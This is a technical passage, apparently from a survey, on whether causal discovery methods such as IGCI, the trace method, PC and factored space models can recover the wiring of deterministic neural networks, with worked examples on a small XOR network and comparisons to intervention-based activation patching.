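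Rounding caused some of the poor results. The slope-based version of IGCI sorts the samples by x and averages the log slopes between neighbouring samples, which are undefined when a value repeats. *A Bayesian Model for Bivariate Causal Inference* (2018) also found that IGCI did significantly worse on data grouped into 16 or 8 bins. Activations saved at low precision would contain many repeated values.

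### Functions without an inverse

IGCI assumes that f is invertible, which a ReLU is not. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and H = ReLU(X), the slope is zero for half the inputs. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula correctly gives X as the cause. But the original program skips neighbouring samples with equal values. After rescaling, all the remaining slopes are 2, so the estimate is positive and the program gives H as the cause. Comparing the ratio of standard deviation to range also wrongly gives H, because the ratio is 0.32 for H and 0.29 for X.

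Daniušis and colleagues consider the non-invertible case easy, because only one of the two variables is then a function of the other. In the XOR network, H1 determines both H2 and Y, but neither determines H1. This correctly suggests the arrow H1 → Y but wrongly suggests H1 → H2. The two inputs cause both H1 and H2, whereas methods for pairs assume that one variable causes the other and that the two have no common cause.

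The same problem affects invertible functions. Suppose two units in the same layer compute U = X² and V = X³ from an input X that is uniform on [0, 1]. Their entropies are −0.31 and −0.90, so IGCI infers U → V although neither unit influences the other. In most networks this is a bigger limitation than the ReLU, because almost all units share inputs. A unit also usually receives many activations, and no single one determines its output. However, a whole layer can be an invertible function of the previous one, so layers are more suitable variables than units.

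### The trace method

Janzing, Hoyer and Schölkopf (2009), in *Telling cause from effect based on high-dimensional observations*, developed a criterion for a linear map Y = AX between vectors. Let C be the covariance matrix of X, and let τ of a matrix be the average of its diagonal entries. Their measure is

Δ(C, A) = log τ(ACAᵀ) − log τ(C) − log τ(AAᵀ)

The first term contains the average variance of the outputs, the second the average variance of the inputs, and the third how strongly the map amplifies its inputs on average. If the map amplifies high-variance and low-variance directions equally on average, the average output variance is the product of the other two quantities and Δ is zero.

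If C is randomly rotated relative to A, the probability that Δ is close to zero provably approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. In the reverse causal direction, the inverse map shrinks the directions that A amplified, which are often those in which Y varies most, so Δ is usually negative. The method computes Δ for both causal directions and chooses the one with the value closer to zero. Daniušis and colleagues show that, for noiseless linear maps, the method is a special case of IGCI with a different reference distribution.

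In simulations with random matrices and very little noise, the method was reliable with as few as five dimensions and ten samples. The researchers also applied random filters and a blur to 16 × 16 images of handwritten digits, then used the method to identify the originals. It gave the right answer in 94 of 100 cases, the wrong answer in two and no answer in four. But they chose the filters without regard to the images, as the postulate requires.

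Later work strengthened the theory under similar assumptions. *Testing whether linear equations are causal* (2012) extends the method to datasets with fewer samples than dimensions, though it acknowledges that its theory needs strong and specific assumptions. *Testing Causality for High Dimensional Data* (2023) proves tighter probability statements for Δ and related measures.

Yang and colleagues report that Chen and co-authors published a nonlinear, kernel-based version of the trace method in 2013, and that Zeng and co-authors extended it from two high-dimensional variables to several in *Nonlinear causal discovery for high-dimensional deterministic data* (2021). These methods assume that all relations among the observed variables are deterministic. A noiseless network satisfies this assumption, unlike the medical survey or the census data.

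Layers with different numbers of inputs and outputs cause a further difficulty. If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, it has no inverse. If it has more, many matrices map the observed outputs back to the inputs equally well, and they give different values of Δ.

### A layer that whitens its inputs

A small example shows how training can make the trace method fail. Suppose a layer multiplies two uncorrelated inputs, with variances 4 and ¼, by weights of ½ and 2 respectively. Both outputs then have variance 1. Transforming inputs into uncorrelated outputs of equal variance is called whitening.

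| Quantity | True direction, X → Y | Reverse direction, Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Input covariance | diag(4, ¼), average 2.125 | diag(1, 1), average 1 |
| Map | diag(½, 2) | diag(2, ½) |
| Map times its transpose | diag(¼, 4), average 2.125 | diag(4, ¼), average 2.125 |
| Output covariance | diag(1, 1), average 1 | diag(4, ¼), average 2.125 |
| Δ | −2·log 2.125 = −1.51 | 0 |

The condition fails in the true direction and holds exactly in the reverse one, so the method identifies Y as the cause. Randomly rotating the inputs before the layer would give an average output variance between 1 (the value whitening produces) and 8.03, with a mean of 4.52.

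Adding dimensions does not help, because a layer with 1,000 inputs made up of 500 such pairs has the same averages and the same two values of Δ. More generally, the outputs of any whitening layer have identity covariance, so Δ is zero in the reverse direction whatever the weights.

Training can favour this kind of layer because gradient descent is slower when inputs have very different variances. Some networks also include part of the operation by design, through batch normalisation, which rescales each unit to the same variance. If the units are uncorrelated, this is equivalent to whitening.

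### Does training always break the postulate?

The central objection to these methods is that training fits a network's weights to its input distribution. New inputs don't change the weights once training has finished, so the network still satisfies the postulate in the sense of influence. But it does not satisfy it in the sense of information, because anyone with the training data, the code and the random seed can in principle regenerate the weights. Given the data, even billions of weights therefore have a short description.

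An untrained network does satisfy the postulate, because its random initial weights have no connection to the data, but it has no learned behaviour to explain.

However, the method can still choose the right direction when the postulate is violated. For a square, invertible layer, the sum of the two values of Δ depends only on the weights. The formula in Janzing and colleagues' second theorem gives this sum as −log(m₁m₂), where m₁ is the average eigenvalue of AAᵀ and m₂ is the average of the eigenvalues' reciprocals. The sum is never positive, so the method chooses the wrong direction only if Δ in the true direction is below half the sum. This happens in the whitening example, where Δ in the true direction is −1.51 and half the sum is −0.75.

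A layer that amplifies high-variance inputs has a positive Δ, and the method cannot infer the wrong direction for it. Suppose we train a linear layer by gradient descent to copy the same two inputs, starting from zero weights. It learns to copy the high-variance input first. When the weight for that input has reached 0.98, the other is only 0.22. Δ is then +0.59 in the true direction and −2.28 in the reverse, so the method infers the correct direction even though training has made the weights depend on the inputs.

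IGCI also depends on whether inputs fall where the function is steep or where it is flat. Suppose a function on [0, 1] has slope 3 in the middle fifth of the interval and slope ½ elsewhere. If 95% of inputs fall in the flat parts, C(X→Y) is −0.60 and the rule infers the correct direction. If 95% fall in the steep part, C(X→Y) is +1.01 and the rule infers the wrong one. A unit that separates two classes often resembles the first case, with most inputs on either side of a steep threshold. Goldfeld and colleagues' finding that training pulls inputs of the same class together is consistent with this case. A unit that spreads its outputs evenly over a fixed range resembles the second case.

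Researchers could try to restore the postulate by feeding the network inputs chosen without reference to its weights, such as Gaussian noise with a randomly rotated covariance. This works for the first layer, where the direction is already known, but the weights of later layers can still depend on those of earlier ones. Suppose a layer with weights ½ and 2 feeds a layer with weights 2 and ½, which undoes its effect. With uncorrelated network inputs of variance 1, Δ for the second layer is again −1.51 in the true direction and 0 in the reverse.

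The arrow from Y to X in the whitening example is wrong for the network, which computes Y from X, but it may correctly describe how the inputs were produced. If an outside process produced them by doubling one independent source and halving another, the whitening layer recovers those sources as Y.

*A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studies the postulate inside networks that generate images. In a toy example, one layer sets the positions of two eyes and the next draws the shape of each eye. If the layers are independent in the required sense, stretching the first one changes only the distance between the eyes. But many other pairs of layers produce exactly the same images, and the paper shows that ordinary gradient descent can settle on a pair that responds differently to stretching. It concludes that training may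 need to enforce independence explicitly.

They also measured independence between layers of a variational autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Their measure, spectral independence, compares how strongly a layer amplifies each spatial frequency with how much of that frequency its input contains. *Telling cause from effect in deterministic linear dynamical systems* (2015) derives a time-series version of this criterion as a limiting case of the trace condition, and *Cause-effect inference through spectral independence in linear dynamical systems* (2021) connects it to IGCI.

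The values for the decoder's layers were close to the one expected under independence, whereas the encoder's varied much more widely, so training does not violate the postulate equally in every network. The difference fits the whitening example, since a decoder turns hidden factors into images and an encoder is meant to recover the factors. But Besserve and colleagues were studying whether networks can generate new kinds of images, and did not test whether the trace method would infer the correct causal direction between layers.

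### Linear models with non-Gaussian sources

A further method uses the shape of the input distributions and does not need the postulate. Yang and colleagues, whose weakened assumption about sources appeared earlier, write a linear model as

X = **A**X + **B**S

In the linear model X = **A**X + **B**S, X contains the recorded variables and S the independent, unrecorded sources. **A** holds the direct effects among the variables, and **B** specifies which sources enter each variable directly. Solving for X gives X = **W**S, with **W** = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹**B**, so every variable is a weighted sum of sources.

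Independent component analysis can estimate **W** from X alone, up to the order and scale of the sources, if the sources are non-Gaussian and no two of them enter all the variables in the same proportions. If the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, so **W** cannot be identified from X.

The earlier example with A = P + Q, B = P + R and C = A + 2B becomes solvable if the inputs are non-Gaussian and we record only A, B and C, so that the inputs count as sources of A and B. The estimated weights are then

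```
A = P + Q
B = P + R
C = 3P + Q + 2R
```

A and B are possible parents of C because each contains some, but not all, of C's sources. Q reaches C only through A, so dividing Q's weight in C by its weight in A gives the effect of A on C, which is 1. The same calculation with R gives the effect of B on C, which is 2. Subtracting A and 2B from C leaves zero, so no source enters C directly.

Yang and colleagues use a version of faithfulness to rule out the alternative that C receives the inputs directly. They assume that no variable's direct weights are an exact combination of other variables' direct weights. If C received the inputs directly, its weights would be (3, 1, 2), which would violate this assumption because they equal A's weights plus twice B's.

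The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate **W** and sort the variables by the number of sources they contain.
2. For each variable, list its possible parents, the variables whose sources are a strict subset of its own.
3. Find the possible parents that receive a source directly which no other possible parent on the list receives directly. Use these sources to calculate the parents' effects, and subtract their contributions.
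4. Remove these parents from the list and repeat step 3, since others may now qualify.
5. Calculate the effects of any remaining possible parents by solving a system of linear equations.
6. Treat whatever is left as coming directly from the sources.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model is identifiable for almost all weights if and only if every variable meets two conditions. Under the first, the sources used in step 3 cannot also enter the variable directly, and the variable cannot directly share a source with any possible parent that step 3 never selects. The second, called the marriage condition after a theorem in combinatorics, requires any k possible parents to contain at least k different sources between them. A network with ten independent inputs therefore fails this condition if any unit has more than ten possible parents.

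In simulations with 5 to 10 variables and uniformly distributed sources, the algorithm was more accurate than four existing linear non-Gaussian methods on data from the new model, even when the two conditions failed. Its accuracy was comparable to theirs on models in which every variable had its own source. It did much better when the estimate of **W** was accurate, so errors in that first step appear to be its main weakness. On the daily returns of five stock indices, it placed the Dow Jones first and found that the Dow Jones, the Japanese Nikkei and a European index affected the Hong Kong index. Yang and colleagues consider this plausible, but it can't be checked because the true graph is unknown.

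The XOR network doesn't fit the model because H2 is the product of X1 and X2, which is not a weighted sum of independent sources. The algorithm can fail even on a linear network if the layers are fully connected, because step 2 then usually finds no possible parents. It then returns a graph in which every unit receives the inputs directly and no unit influences another.

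## Variables defined as functions of other variables

Interpretability researchers often study quantities they compute from activations after the network has run. A probe direction is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights chosen to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is negated. A layer average is a weighted sum with equal weights, and a sparse autoencoder feature is usually a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

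If a dataset contains the activations of several units and a quantity defined from them, such as their average, the activations determine that quantity by definition. The network itself does not compute the average, because later units receive the individual activations. Philosophers of science call this relation between the activations and their average constitution rather than causation.

Suppose a researcher adds the average of the hidden layer, M = (H1 + H2)/2, to the data from the XOR network. On the four inputs M is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so M and H1 determine each other. If its independence tests are exact, PC-stable now deletes every edge except H1 – M, which comes from the researcher's formula.

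A probe can also be mistaken for a real unit. For example, the probe H1 − H2 computes OR, because it is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Since Y = H1 − 2·H2, the output also equals the probe minus H2. The recorded values therefore can't show whether the output unit receives H1 or the probe, although the wiring shows that it receives H1.

### Averages and whole layers

Climate scientists face a similar choice of variables when they ask whether sea temperatures across the Pacific influence air pressure over the Atlantic. Each quantity is a vector with one number per grid point. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl et al., 2025) compares three approaches: running causal discovery on all the grid points, replacing each vector with an average or similar summary, and testing whole vectors for independence.

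Summarizing a vector can lose the relation of interest. Researchers often keep only a vector's first principal component, the weighted sum with the largest variance. If the main influence runs between the second components, causal discovery on the first components will not find it. Ninad and colleagues favour testing whole vectors. Because such tests are difficult in high dimensions, they also propose scores for checking whether a summary preserves the independences among the vectors.

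Using whole layers as variables avoids mixing units with their averages, but a noiseless network is still deterministic. In the XOR network, the input pair, the hidden pair and Y then behave like the exam mark, the pass and the college place, and PC keeps only the edge between the input pair and the hidden pair.

### Gebharter's proposal

In 2017 the philosopher Alexander Gebharter proposed using PC to find which parts of a system constitute one of its higher-level behaviours. Casini and Baumgartner (2023) summarise and criticise his argument in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*.

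Gebharter argues that constitution and direct causation produce the same patterns in data. Once we know the state of every constituent, nothing else helps predict the behaviour, just as if the constituents were its deterministic direct causes. If we know only some of the constituents, the behaviour remains partly uncertain, as it does with ordinary noisy causes. PC could therefore find both kinds of relation in one run. Researchers usually know which things are parts of which, so they could sort the edges into constitutive and causal ones afterwards. The proposal is attractive because experiments cannot change a whole without changing its parts. For example, nobody can change a layer's average without changing at least one unit.

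Gebharter knew that determinism causes trouble for PC and considered two ways to avoid it. One was to leave out some constituents, so that the rest no longer determine the whole. He rejected this because an omitted constituent can act as a hidden common cause. For example, if a researcher records a layer's average but only half its units, the missing units influence both the average and the next layer, so PC may connect the average directly to the next layer.

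Gebharter chose to record all the constituents but only two levels, so that no variable is a part of a part of another. This excludes chains in which one variable determines a second and the second determines a third. According to Casini and Baumgartner, he assumed without argument that determinism breaks faithfulness only through such chains.

### The amplifier and the show of hands

Casini and Baumgartner's main counterexample is an amplifier with two transistors in series. The first multiplies the voltage by 2 and the second by 4. If the input I is 2 volts and there is no noise, the first transistor adds A = 2 volts and the second adds B = 12 volts, for a total gain G of 14 volts. A loudspeaker then distorts the signal by an amount S. Noise can affect A and B, but G always equals A + B.

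Although there are only two levels here, any two of A, B and G determine the third. Each of the three is therefore independent of I and S given the other two. If its independence tests give exact answers, PC removes every edge between these three variables and I and S, even though the input affects both transistors. The resulting graph violates the causal Markov condition, and Casini and Baumgartner point out that no other graph fits all the independences either.

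The same happens with any function that can be solved for each of its inputs. Every weighted sum without zero weights has this property, including layer averages and most probe directions. For example, if we know a layer's average and all its units but one, we can calculate the last unit.

Functions without this property can also mislead PC. Suppose a person votes by raising at least one hand, and a decision depends, with some noise, on whether they voted. Which hand they raised makes no difference, so the decision is independent of both hands given the vote. The hands also determine the vote, so the decision is independent of the vote given the hands. PC therefore deletes all three edges to the decision and leaves it unconnected. The same pattern of independences appears in the list of numbers and their mean that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that some distributions have no faithful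 graph.

To reconcile some of these independences with faithfulness, Gebharter accepts that higher-level behaviours have no effects and that their only causes are their constituents. Casini and Baumgartner object that few philosophers who study mechanisms would agree, since biologists and social scientists routinely look for causes and effects of such behaviours.

For a layer average, however, Gebharter's view is usually correct. Unless the network computes the average, as some normalisation layers do, no later unit receives it as input, so a causal graph should have no arrows out of it. PC still fails, because the average and all the other units in the layer together determine each remaining unit. The resulting independences would lead PC to delete the units' true edges.

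### Skipping the deterministic tests

One possible repair is PCD, the variant of PC that ignores independences due to determinism. It keeps the affected edges and marks them with a question mark, so the input and the gains stay connected in the amplifier.

However, distortion depends on the two gains only through the input and the total gain. S is therefore independent of A and B given I and G, although I and G do not determine S. PCD uses this independence to delete the edges from A and B to S. It keeps the edge between G and S, so the graph satisfies the Markov condition and the mistake cannot be detected from the data. Casini and Baumgartner consider PCD even less suitable than PC for this reason.

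How much this mistake matters depends on how people use the graph. Suppose a later unit depends on a layer only through one weighted sum, and PCD connects the layer to that unit through the sum. An engineer can still conclude that overwriting a unit in the layer may change the later unit. But the graph misleads an engineer who treats the sum as a separate component that can change while every unit in the layer stays the same.

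### Simulated amplifiers

Casini and Baumgartner tested whether the edges that PC finds are reliable, even if missing edges prove little. They simulated an amplifier with three additional variables to make it easier for PC to find the directions of edges. All relations were linear, and all noise was Gaussian. They generated 2,000 datasets of 10,000 observations each. G was exactly A + B in half of the datasets and had its own noise in the other half.

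| Independence test | Total gain G | False edges | False directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher z | exact sum | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| Fisher z | with its own noise | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| RCIT, a fast nonlinear test | exact sum | 26.8% | 30.0% |
| RCIT | with its own noise | 20.3% | 24.1% |

The percentages are shares of the edges or directions in PC's output. With Fisher z, one determined variable tripled the share of false edges, though PC also found more of the true edges (81.8%, compared with 72.7% when G had noise). PC often missed the second transistor's role, and the arrow from B to G appeared in only 13.5% of the graphs with an exact sum, compared with 61.6% of those with noise. RCIT detected the deterministic independences more often than Fisher z but missed almost half of the true edges.

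Casini and Baumgartner attribute the false edges under Fisher z to a partial correlation that grows to infinity when its denominator becomes zero. But the numerator is also zero, so the result depends on the software. They used pcalg, whose pseudoinverse kept the false edge H1 – H2 in the XOR network and probably kept many of the false edges here.

Casini and Baumgartner's error rates also depend on a philosophical assumption. They wanted to be fair to Gebharter, so they assumed that the total gain has no causes except the transistors and no effects. They therefore counted an arrow from the input to the total gain as an error, and this arrow appeared in 68.7% of the graphs with an exact sum and Fisher z. Someone who believes that the input causes the total gain would count it as correct. Casini and Baumgartner's way of counting is right for a layer average that the network never computes.

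### Partial determinism

In *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm*, Glymour and Ramsey accept that PC fails when one variable fully determines another, but argue that composition usually involves only partial determinism. For example, an object that contains bronze must contain copper, but an object without bronze may or may not contain copper.

This difference can be enough for PC to find the right edges. Butter contains milk fat, and milk fat contains fatty acids. Suppose we record which of the three are present in each of many foods. Foods with butter always contain the other two. Among foods without butter, cheese contains both milk fat and fatty acids, margarine contains only fatty acids, and sugar contains neither. Milk fat and fatty acids are therefore dependent given butter, so PC keeps the edge between them. Butter and fatty acids are independent given milk fat, because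 food with milk fat always contains fatty acids and food without it never contains butter, so PC correctly deletes the edge between them.

Glymour and Ramsey also simulated a structure based on one of Casini and Baumgartner's diagrams. Each of its four variables indicates whether a kind of object is present. PC and a score-based search both recovered every causal and constitutive relation from 1,000 cases, although PC does not distinguish between the two kinds of relation. Glymour and Ramsey tried very few probability tables and caution that others might give different results. In their table, an object can be absent even when both of its components are present, so the components do not fully determine whether the object is present, whereas units fully determine their average.

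Their reply therefore applies better to some learned features than to averages or probes. An active "poodle" feature may determine the value of "dog", but an inactive one does not, so tests that condition on "poodle" can use the inputs without poodles. The problem returns if the data also include the units from which researchers compute both features, because those units determine the features completely.

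Glymour and Ramsey doubt that scientists need an algorithm to discover that bronze contains copper, since collecting the data already requires recognising both. They think it is more useful to infer composition from its effects, and describe a project for NASA that used PC to identify carbonates in rocks. Each row of the data was a frequency, and each column held the light spectrum of a known mineral or of the unknown rock. An edge between the rock and a carbonate suggested that the rock contained it. PC's conditional tests helped rule out minerals that merely had similar spectra.

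In the Mojave Desert, the method agreed with experts about the presence of carbonates in 15 of 20 samples. On a library of rock spectra, a human expert spent twelve hours and made only one mistake about the two most common carbonates, but missed almost all the others. PC took a few minutes, and made more mistakes about the two common carbonates but found many more of the others. The method needs a library of known components, but it works however the dispute about constitution is resolved.

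### A sample space made of independent factors

Both sides of this debate keep the causal graph and ask whether constitution can fit into it. Garrabrant and colleagues' factored space models instead treat a unit, its layer's average and the network's output in the same way, as functions of some independent sources of variation. The finite version has four parts:

1. **Factors.** List the independent sources of variation. The sample space contains every combination of their values, so it is the product of the sets of values that the factors can take.
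2. **Variables.** Every variable is a function on this space. Several variables may be functions of one another.
3. **Histories.** The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it.
4. **Structural independence.** Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common.

For two coins, the factors are coin 1 and coin 2, and the sample space is HH, HT, TH and TT. The history of "coin 1 shows heads" is {1}, and the history of "the coins match" is {1, 2}. These histories overlap, so the variables are not structurally independent. If coin 2 is fair, they are still independent, because the coins match half the time whatever coin 1 shows. If coin 2 shows heads 60% of the time, they are dependent, because the coins match with probability 0.6 when coin 1 shows heads and 0.4 when it shows tails.

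The fundamental theorem states that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent in every distribution that keeps the factors independent. Structural independence therefore includes the independences that determinism creates, since those hold whatever the probabilities, but excludes any that hold only for particular probabilities, such as when a coin is fair.

### Histories after conditioning

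Learning the value of a variable rules out some outcomes, which can change the histories of the others. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, states the finite rule for an event C, the set of outcomes that remain possible. A set of factors J can serve as a history of X given C only if it meets two requirements:

- within C, the factors in J determine X;
- within C, every remaining combination of values for the factors in J can occur with every remaining combination for the other factors.

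The history of X given C is the smallest such set. The requirement about combinations ensures that the factors in J are still independent of the others once we know C. If we draw the outcomes on a grid, with J along the rows and the remaining factors along the columns, C must form a complete rectangle after we remove the rows and columns that contain no outcomes in C.

| What we know | Possible outcomes | History of coin 1 | History of coin 2 |
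|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | HH, HT, TH, TT | {1} | {2} |
| Coin 1 shows heads | HH, HT | empty | {2} |
| The coins match | HH, TT | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| At least one coin shows heads | HH, HT, TH | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |

Given that coin 1 shows heads, it is a constant, so no factors are needed to determine it. Its history is therefore empty and cannot overlap with any other variable's.

If the coins match, coin 1 still determines its own value, but {1} fails the requirement about combinations because each coin can show heads or tails, yet heads on one never occurs with tails on the other. The smallest set that qualifies for either coin is {1, 2}. The histories now overlap, and the coins are dependent given that they match.

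Two variables are structurally independent given a third if, for every value of the third, their histories conditional on that value do not overlap. The theorem also holds for these conditional histories. The same rule therefore covers both the dependence created by conditioning on a collider and the independence of a determined variable from everything else.

Causal graphs fit into this framework. If every variable has its own noise, that noise can supply the factors. Mayer reports that Garrabrant and colleagues show how to convert any acyclic graph into a factored space in which structural independence is equivalent to d-separation. A variable's history then includes the histories of all its ancestors, so histories also order the variables. Garrabrant and colleagues call this order structural time. Mayer's text reverses the inclusion, apparently by mistake.

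### The XOR network as a factored space

The XOR network has two factors, the input bits, and its sample space consists of the four possible inputs. The hidden layer's average, M, can be added as a variable without special treatment.

| Variable | Value on inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | History |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | {X1} |
| X2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | {X2} |
| H1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | {X1, X2} |
| H2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | {X1, X2} |
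| Y | 0, 1, 1, 0 | {X1, X2} |
| M | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | {X1, X2} |

Conditional histories correctly imply H2 ⟂ Y | H1, which D-separation does not. For each value of H1, both H2 and Y are constant, so their histories are empty. X1 and X2 are not structurally independent given H1. When H1 is 1, the possible inputs are 01 and 10, which do not form a rectangle, so X1 and X2 both have the history {X1, X2}.

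There are 80 possible independence tests between pairs of the network's five original variables. The variables are independent in 36 of these tests, and structural independence identifies exactly those 36. It would leave out the coincidental independence of X1 and Y that arises with fair bits.

The approach also takes the weights into account. In the earlier variant with H2 = ReLU(2·X1 + X2 − 1), the histories of H2 and Y given H1 overlap, so the criterion correctly classifies H2 and Y as dependent given H1. As Mayer explains, structural independence uses the exact functions that determine the variables, which D-separation leaves unspecified.

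But the histories do not show how the network computes its output. H1, H2, Y and M all have the same history, so structural time places the inputs before the other variables but does not order the rest. In any fully connected network, almost every unit depends on every input and so has the full history. The histories therefore do not distinguish a hidden unit from an output, or from an average that the network never computes.

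Histories are more informative when units receive only some of the inputs. In the earlier example with A = P + Q, B = P + R and C = A + 2B, the histories of A, B and C are {P, Q}, {P, R} and {P, Q, R}, which correctly place A and B before C. The histories would be the same if C received P, Q and R directly, so they still do not show which units are connected.

Process noise can restore the order. If H1, H2 and Y each have their own noise, each noise term is a further factor. The history of each hidden unit is then the two inputs and its own noise, while the history of Y contains all five factors. Structural time places both hidden units before Y and does not order them relative to each other, which matches the wiring. It also places the average M before Y, because M's history includes both hidden units' noise but not Y's, although M does not influence Y.

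### Finding the factors from data

These calculations assume that the factors are known. When researchers have only data, they have to infer which factors could have produced it. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the forerunner of factored space models, studies this problem for finite sets.

In the XOR network, three variables, X1, X2 and Y, each divide the four possible rows into equal halves. Any two of them identify the row, so any two could be the factors. With input probabilities of 0.4, only X1 and X2 are independent, so only this pair fits the data. The inputs have smaller histories than the other variables and therefore come first. This order is correct, and it is missing from PC-stable's empty graph. With fair bits, all three pairs would be independent, and the data would not determine whether Y was an input or an output.

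The search quickly becomes harder as the number of outcomes grows. A set of 8 outcomes has 1,681 possible factorisations, including the trivial one with a single factor, and a set of 16 has about 180 billion. The recorded outcomes may also fail to form a product. If the input 11 never occurred, the XOR network's data would contain only three different rows. Because three is prime, these rows allow only one factor, and any other explanation must assume outcomes or factors that nobody observed. Text has the same problem, because most combinations of tokens never occur as sentences.

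Researchers must also estimate the independences from samples, and factored spaces do not solve the problems that statistical tests have with noiseless activations.

Real-valued activations and Gaussian noise require infinite sample spaces, which the finite theory does not cover. Mayer extends the theorem to infinite spaces and to infinitely many factors. In this version, a variable's history given Z is random, because it can change with the value of Z, and it is defined only up to events of probability zero. Mayer also shows with a counterexample that the rectangle condition is no longer enough. He expects this work to lead to better statistical methods for causal discovery, but his paper does not provide an algorithm.

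### A separation rule for maxima

A less general approach is to keep the causal graph and adapt d-separation to one class of functions. In a max-linear model, each variable is the largest of several numbers:

Xᵢ = max(cⱼᵢXⱼ over all parents j, Zᵢ)

The c's are positive weights and Zᵢ is the variable's own noise. Researchers use these models for extreme events that spread through a system, such as financial losses. Whenever a parent's term is larger than the noise and the other terms, the variable is an exact multiple of that parent. This can create independences that d-separation does not imply.

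Suppose X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X1 also influences X3 directly. If the direct weight is 0.5 and the other two weights are 1, then X2 is always at least as large as X1, so the direct term 0.5·X1 is never the maximum. X1 and X3 are therefore independent given X2, despite the arrow between them. This holds whenever the direct weight is at most the product of the other two.

*A PC Algorithm for Max-Linear Bayesian Networks* (Améndola, Hollering and Nowell, 2025) uses two rules designed for these models. The simpler one, \*-separation, ignores the weights and treats a path as open only if it is open under d-separation and contains at most one collider. In the graph X1 → X4 ← X2 → X5 ← X3, conditioning on X4 and X5 opens the path from X1 to X3 under d-separation but not under \*-separation, because the path has two colliders. X1 and X3 are in fact independent given X4 and X5.

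PC returns the same result whether its tests are answered using \*-separation or d-separation. It cannot delete a true edge, because the edge is a path without colliders and is therefore always open. In a noiseless network, however, the additional independences often hold between directly connected units.

The other rule, C\*-separation, also uses the weights. It covers cases like the weak direct influence of X1 on X3, and for almost all weights it matches the independences in the distribution exactly. Améndola and colleagues' algorithm, PCstar, uses this rule to direct some edges that PC leaves undirected. Like PC, PCstar omits an arrow whose influence never shows in the data.

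These guarantees do not apply to ReLU networks. A ReLU also takes a maximum, but it compares a weighted sum with zero, whereas a max-linear model compares separate terms with a random number. Because zero replaces the random number, a ReLU unit has no noise of its own, and its parents determine it completely.

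## Intervening on activations instead of testing independence

Anyone who has a network's weights can pause its computation, overwrite an activation and let the pass continue. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask readers to imagine neuroscientists who could record and change any activity in a brain. They point out that researchers already have such access to artificial networks, limited only by computing time. This access lets researchers measure causal effects directly instead of inferring them from independences.

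Three kinds of intervention are common:

- **Hard interventions** overwrite a variable with a chosen value, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Setting a unit to zero is an example.
- **Soft interventions** change the formula for a variable without fixing its value. Process noise is a random soft intervention.
- **Activation patching** is a hard intervention that takes its value from another run. The researcher records a unit's activation on one input and writes it into the network's run on a different input, so the unit always receives a value that it takes on some real input.

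### Why determinism does no harm

An independence test fails when the conditioning set fixes a variable's value, but an intervention can still change that value directly. A researcher runs the network on an input, then runs it again on the same input with one activation overwritten. Because the network is deterministic, the two runs would be identical without the intervention, so the intervention caused any difference between them. One input is enough to show an effect, without a statistical test.

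Medical trials have to compare groups because nobody can treat and not treat the same patient at the same time, but comparing groups can hide effects. In the XOR network with fair bits, Y looks unrelated to X1, although changing X1 always changes Y. Comparing two runs on the same input, one with X1 changed, reveals the effect.

To test for an arrow from A to B, we hold the other variables fixed, change A and see whether B changes. The XOR network gives these results:

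| Change | Held fixed | Result | Edge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 from 0 to 1 | X2 = 0 | H1 rises from 0 to 1 | yes |
| X1 from 0 to 1 | X2 = 1 | H2 rises from 0 to 1 | yes |
| H1 from 0 to 1 | H2 = 0 | Y rises from 0 to 1 | yes |
| H2 from 0 to 1 | H1 = 0 | Y falls from 0 to −2 | yes |
| X1 from 0 to 1 | H1 and H2, at any values | Y stays the same | no |
| H1 to any value | X1 and X2, at any values | H2 stays the same | no |

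X2 behaves like X1, the inputs do not affect each other, and overwriting a variable never changes one that the network computes earlier. The tests therefore find all six true edges, with their directions, and no false ones, whereas PC-stable deleted all six even when given exact independences.

Some effects appear only at certain values of the variables held fixed. For example, when X2 is 0, H2 is 0 whatever X1 is. Finding no effect therefore rules out an arrow only if the researcher has tried every relevant combination of values, which is easy for five variables and impossible for a large network.

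### States that no input produces

On the four inputs, H1 and H2 take only three pairs of values: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The first two pairs reveal the arrow H1 → Y, because H1 changes while H2 stays at 0. No two pairs have the same H1 and different values of H2, so any test of H2 → Y has to create a combination that no input produces. For example, setting H1 = 0 and H2 = 1 gives Y = −2, although Y is 0 or 1 on every real input. Patching does not avoid this, because H1 = 0 and H2 = 1 each occur on some input but never on the same one.

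The missing combinations also make H2 and Y independent given H1. Suppose a second network had the same hidden units but computed Y = H1·(2 − H1), without using H2. Its activations would match the XOR network's on all four inputs, so no amount of recorded data could distinguish the two. Setting H1 = 0 and H2 = 1 does distinguish them, because Y is then −2 in the XOR network and 0 in the second network.

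The difference matters to an engineer who plans to remove H2, because setting H2 to 0 changes the XOR network's output on input 11 from 0 to 2 but has no effect on the second network's output.

### Discovering the graph from interventions alone

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) presents a way to learn a causal graph from hard interventions without testing independence. The main motivation is biology, where one pathway often compensates for another, so independence tests miss a causal link.

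A weaker assumption, intervention-immediacy faithfulness, can replace faithfulness. B is a most immediate child of A if the arrow from A to B is the only directed path between them. Overwriting A must change the distribution of every such child. This must also hold after the researcher overwrites other variables, which blocks the paths through them.

The assumption allows paths to cancel, as in the earlier example, where overwriting X alone does not change Z. If the researcher also holds Y fixed, only the direct path is left, and overwriting X changes Z.

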